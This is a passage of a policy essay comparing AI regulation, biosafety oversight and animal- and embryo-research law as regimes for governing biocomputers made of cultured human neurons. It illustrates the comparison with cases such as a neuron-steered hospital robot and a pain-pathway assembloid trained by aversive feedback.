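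One objection is that meeting the AI Act's definition of an AI system changes little. In Conventus Law's *EU*, lawyers at Linklaters call the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and consider the definition largely academic outside the few categories that the Act regulates closely. Whether or not a court ruled that a neuron culture playing Doom is an AI system, its owner would have almost the same duties.

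A definition can also cover things its drafters barely considered. Stanford Law School describes the same difficulty with neurotechnology, where the OECD and the MIND Act, a US Senate bill, use wording much like UNESCO's. Until lawmakers clarify this wording, scientists, investors and insurers cannot tell which rules apply. Companies that build biocomputers face similar uncertainty under the AI Act, because the Commission devotes only half a sentence to the Act's biological clause.

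The more basic objection to neutrality is that a regulator who treats neurons and silicon alike can protect people from injury by a robot but has no reason to ask questions that arise only because the material is human tissue. These include who gave the cells and whether the cells could ever suffer.

Finally, supporters of AI safety regimes can say that AI testers have methods that biosafety officials lack, but those methods suit systems that stay the same between runs, and living tissue changes. Sirbu and Floridi suggest monitoring a biological computer's state continuously, using machine learning to flag anomalies. For a CL1, this could mean tracking the firing rate and the number of responsive electrodes. Researchers would first have to show that unusual readings predict unsafe behaviour, since a culture might look healthy and still behave unsafely.

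### The case for biosafety officials

A biocomputer contains living human material from the day the cells arrive until someone kills them with bleach or steam. Supporters of the biosafety regime can argue that its officials already know how to track such material and already inspect premises. An inspector at a data centre can count the units, read the labels on the frozen vials and ask who is responsible for the waste.

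In practice, biosafety officials track living material mainly because of infection or added genes, so using their records to follow the field would count manufacturing methods.

Another advantage of biosafety committees is that they match their controls to the risk. A committee could in principle rank flat, untrained cultures lowest on a similar scale, trained cultures higher, and joined brain regions with a working brainstem highest.

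The difficulty is deciding what each step on that scale would require. Biosafety levels work because each precaution, such as drawing air into the room, blocks a known route of harm. Ventilation does not make a culture that remembers its training overnight safer. If the concern is suffering, the precautions would have to protect the tissue rather than the staff. Legislators could borrow the idea of levels, but they would have to write the requirements for each one from scratch, with help from people who do not usually sit on biosafety committees.

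Sirbu and Floridi make the strongest argument that biocomputing has outgrown existing biosafety guidance, but it concerns computers made of bacteria rather than neurons. These computers may need far larger populations of bacteria than the American guidelines for genetic research were written for. The bacteria could escape, pass genes to other microbes and disrupt ecosystems. Sirbu and Floridi therefore want specific containment standards, real-time monitoring, plans for breaches and staff training.

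Neurons do not divide, so adding units to a rack would create more waste and more chances for contamination, but nothing that could spread by itself. Sirbu and Floridi's argument supports giving biosafety officials a leading role in governing bacterial computing but only a supporting role in governing computers built from neurons.

### What the 1975 meeting could solve

The organisers of the 2025 Asilomar Conference chose the California conference centre where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists at the 1975 meeting feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. They agreed to match containment to the estimated danger, partly by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

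That approach suited the problem because the feared harm had a physical route, from the flask to the drain to the outside world, and researchers could test whether a strain survived it. By this standard, cultured human neurons are almost ideal, since they cannot live outside their equipment.

The Asilomar Conference report contrasts the 1975 meeting, which it describes as mainly about accidental release, with the questions about organoids, which concern moral status, animal welfare, consent and effects on society. Stricter containment would not resolve any of these. Even in 1975 the biosafety approach left much out, because the organisers set aside biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes.

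Two lessons still apply. The scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, and NIH could loosen its controls when the evidence allowed. A register or review trigger for trained tissue could likewise start cautiously and be relaxed if years of monitoring found no problems. But NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded much of the work, and it has no such power over a privately funded company that rents out neurons.

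### The case for neither

If the main unsolved problems concern donors and the tissue, the best models may come from outside both AI safety and biosafety. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, pointed out that existing regulations did not cover questions about an organoid's moral status. British law on human tissue protects the donor, and the legal scholar Emily Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, finds no precedent for regulating research on tissue in a dish that could itself be harmed. She proposes combining principles from the laws on tissue, embryos and animal research.

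A tissue authority is the obvious body to protect donors' wishes, but Britain's does not oversee cell lines. Parliament could extend its remit to all cell lines, but this would add a regulator to every laboratory that grows cancer cells. Extending it only to human neurons used for computing would affect fewer laboratories and would cover the use that donors were least likely to expect.

Embryo law is much stricter. A British scientist needs a licence, must show that the research requires embryos, and commits a crime by growing one beyond 14 days or past the first sign of a body axis, whichever comes first. Jackson thinks most of these rules would be too burdensome for organoids. A rule that allowed organoids only where animals would not do, for example, would lead to more animal experiments. But she sees a use for a fixed limit on development, because scientists and the public would both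 know where it was.

The reasoning behind embryo law is useful too, since it does not assume that an embryo feels anything. Parliament wanted people to treat embryos with respect, though Mary Warnock, whose committee designed the system, later said that "non-frivolously" would have been a better word. By that standard, an official could object today to using a flat culture of neurons to play Doom, even without evidence that the culture is sentient. The official would still have to explain why neurons deserve more respect than other cultured cells.

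Animal-research law comes closest to dealing with suffering. British officials weigh a project's expected harm against its expected benefit, and the law rules out some purposes, such as testing cosmetics. Legislators could likewise forbid commercial computing on tissue that might be sentient, but still let officials consider medical projects on the same tissue.

Jackson suggests that a similar law could require scientists to stop at once if they saw evidence of distress, but such evidence is hard to get from an organoid. An injured animal may choose food or water that contains a painkiller, which is evidence that it is in pain, but an organoid cannot make that choice. Ishida and colleagues add that a response to a harmful stimulus is not the same as feeling pain. They recommend starting from good practice in animal research but expect that part of any system for sentient organoids would have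 to be new.

China's 2025 organoid guidelines belong to neither regime. Luo and Xie interpret them as prohibiting organoids with advanced neural functions but providing no indicators a laboratory could use to determine whether it had made one.

None of these models protects pedestrians from a robot controlled by living neurons. An animal inspector can judge whether a project justifies its harm to the tissue, but is not trained to assess whether a robot can brake safely.

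### A culture rented over the cloud

Suppose an AI researcher in Lisbon rents a flat culture in Melbourne for a month to predict how oil spills spread. According to ScienceAlert, a team at the University of California, San Diego, has proposed using organoid-based systems for such predictions in the Amazon by 2028, and both Cortical Labs and FinalSpark expect AI researchers among their customers.

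The AI Act would exempt the work while it was purely research. If a Portuguese coastguard later relied on the forecasts, the Act could apply, but spill forecasting is not on its list of high-risk uses. In Melbourne, the host company would follow the gene-technology rules if the cells contained added genes.

Both regimes would let the project go ahead, and neither has much reason to stop it. The unanswered questions are whether the donor's consent covers the work and what stimulation the tissue received during the month. The host could easily answer both. Scientists who take cells from the European bank EBiSC already sign an agreement that permits research and forbids trying to identify donors. A host could put the same terms in its contract with each customer. If a donor had allowed only research, a paid forecast for an oil company might break the agreement, and the host could refuse the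 booking.

No law in the example currently requires the host to check or to keep a log, so doing so would be voluntary. The case gives little support to either regime, but a good deal to a simple duty to keep records.

### A culture steering a robot near people

For years, researchers have published experiments in which cultured neurons control robots. Barros and colleagues cite a robot controlled in a closed loop by a neuronal culture, and Schottlender and colleagues list a paper on controlling a robot arm with artificial and biological networks together. The Commission's example of an AI system that learns by trial and error is also a robot arm, one that grasps objects.

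Suppose a hospital uses a neuron-steered robot to carry linen along its corridors at 1.5 metres a second, and the software counts spikes for one second before each decision. If a child steps out just after a decision, the robot will travel about 1.5 metres before the neurons can change its path. A separate sensor that cuts the motor within a tenth of a second would limit that distance to 15 centimetres, plus the braking distance.

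A regulator should therefore require the separate sensor, whatever the neurons have learned. Testers should also check what happens when the culture dies. If equal counts on the left and right mean "go straight on", a dead culture will send the robot straight down the corridor, because both counts will be zero. The software therefore needs to stop the robot when the neurons stop firing.

AI and product-safety regulators are the right people for this case because they have tests and can take a dangerous machine off the market. In the EU, duties under the AI Act would add to those under other laws, which IAPP notes can include medical device rules.

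Biosafety officials would have little to do. If the robot carried the culture on board and crashed, it might spill some tested human cells that someone would have to clean up. If the culture stayed in a rack and sent commands over the network, a crash could not spill any cells.

The neurons would mainly make it harder to decide who pays for an injury. Ishida and colleagues warn that liability is unclear when organoids work with AI and machines. The hospital might blame the robot's maker, the maker might blame the host for a tired culture, and the host might blame the cell supplier for a bad batch. AI law can assign the duty to test before a sale, but a court would still have to decide which failure caused the accident, possibly after the culture had died.

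### An assembloid trained by unpleasant feedback

For the hardest case, suppose a company joins sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids into an assembloid that recreates the human pain pathway. The company keeps it alive for two years, trains it to sort images for paying customers, and stimulates the start of the pathway after every mistake.

Under AI law, the feedback is just a training setting, and a company that only sorts holiday photographs has almost no duties. A biosafety committee would assign the cells the same containment level as any other tested human cells. Animal inspectors have no role because there is no animal. A cell bank might object if the donor had refused brain research, but it would first have to find out about the project. In Britain or the United States, nobody would clearly have the power to stop the project.

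Officials with powers like those of animal research regulators would ask why the work needed living tissue, and the company would have no good answer, since ordinary software sorts images. They would also ask for a milder method. DishBrain's cultures learned less when silence replaced the random pulses after a miss, so the company might argue that the harsher signal is necessary. But slower photograph sorting is a minor loss, and officials applying a harm-benefit test could reasonably conclude that avoiding it doesn't justify the harsher signal.

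Nobody could reliably recognise distress in the tissue, so the trigger would have to be the design, meaning which regions the company joins and which pathways it stimulates. Luo and Xie would add functional markers, such as synchronised firing over long distances, as triggers for an ethics review before anyone continues the work or destroys the tissue.

Jackson discusses the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki's argument that a regulator can make two opposite mistakes, permitting research that wrongs the tissue or forbidding research that does not. Żuradzki thinks people who favour precaution must justify their assumption that the first mistake is worse. For a study of a new painkiller, it is uncertain which is worse, because a mistaken ban would harm patients. For image sorting, a mistaken ban would cost a company some revenue. The case for a compulsory licence is therefore strongest for commercial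 computing on tissue built to carry pain signals. Even there, it rests on the possibility that such tissue feels something, which no experiment has shown.

### Dividing the work

The cases point to different officials, so a government could divide the duties by danger:

| Who | Duty | When it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell supplier | Send the donor's conditions with every vial | Before the cells leave the bank |
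| Company that hosts the tissue | Register the system and log who uses it and with what stimulation | When it connects the tissue to electronics |
| Biosafety officials | Check for infection, added genes and safe disposal | When the cells arrive |
| AI and product-safety regulators | Test the whole device, including its emergency stop | Before it acts near people or makes high-risk decisions |
| A licensing body modelled on animal research | Weigh harm against benefit, and refuse if necessary | When the tissue's design meets an agreed marker |

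Officials already do some of the work in the third and fourth rows. The other duties mostly depend on contracts and goodwill.

Somebody would have to connect the regimes. The simplest arrangement is a single register with a short form, on which the host states whether the cells carry added genes, what the output controls, which brain regions are present and what the donor allowed. Each answer would determine which office, if any, the project goes to. A student's Pong experiment might need only the form, which would help avoid the over-regulation of harmless work that Ishida and colleagues also warn against.

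No existing body is an obvious choice to run the register. Some participants at Asilomar thought questions such as sentience might lie outside the stem-cell society's expertise. Luo and Xie propose an international platform, perhaps under the OECD or the World Health Organization, with specialised ethics committees at research institutions. Such a platform could compare national registers but could not shut down a laboratory. In Britain, the Home Office unit that regulates animal research has relevant experience dealing with private companies and weighing harm against benefit, but it would need help with consent forms and robots.

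Dividing the duties would also create problems. If a customer moved a culture from playing a game to controlling a robot arm, the AI regulator might never hear of it unless the host had to update the register. The three offices might give conflicting orders. An AI tester could ask for 3,000 runs to show that a device is reliable, which might mean thousands of rounds of the feedback that a welfare reviewer wants to reduce. After an accident, an investigator would want to keep the culture alive as evidence, while the biosafety plan would call for destroying it. A law that divided the duties would have to specify whose orders take priority.

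Oversight across borders is harder. The customer, the host, the donor and the robot may be in four different countries. Ishida and colleagues expect some researchers to choose the places with the weakest rules. Luo and Xie ask who would regulate an advanced organoid on the International Space Station. The same question applies to a data centre in a permissive country, which companies are likely to build much sooner.

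If legislators insisted on one lead regime, AI regulators would be the better choice for devices that act on people, and biosafety officials for work with viruses or other dangerous agents. The choice would matter little for tissue that stays in a rack, as it does in most of today's commercial units, because the work would continue much as it does now under either regime. Two of the three cases describe products that nobody yet sells, so they can show which officials have the right tools, but not how often anyone would need them.
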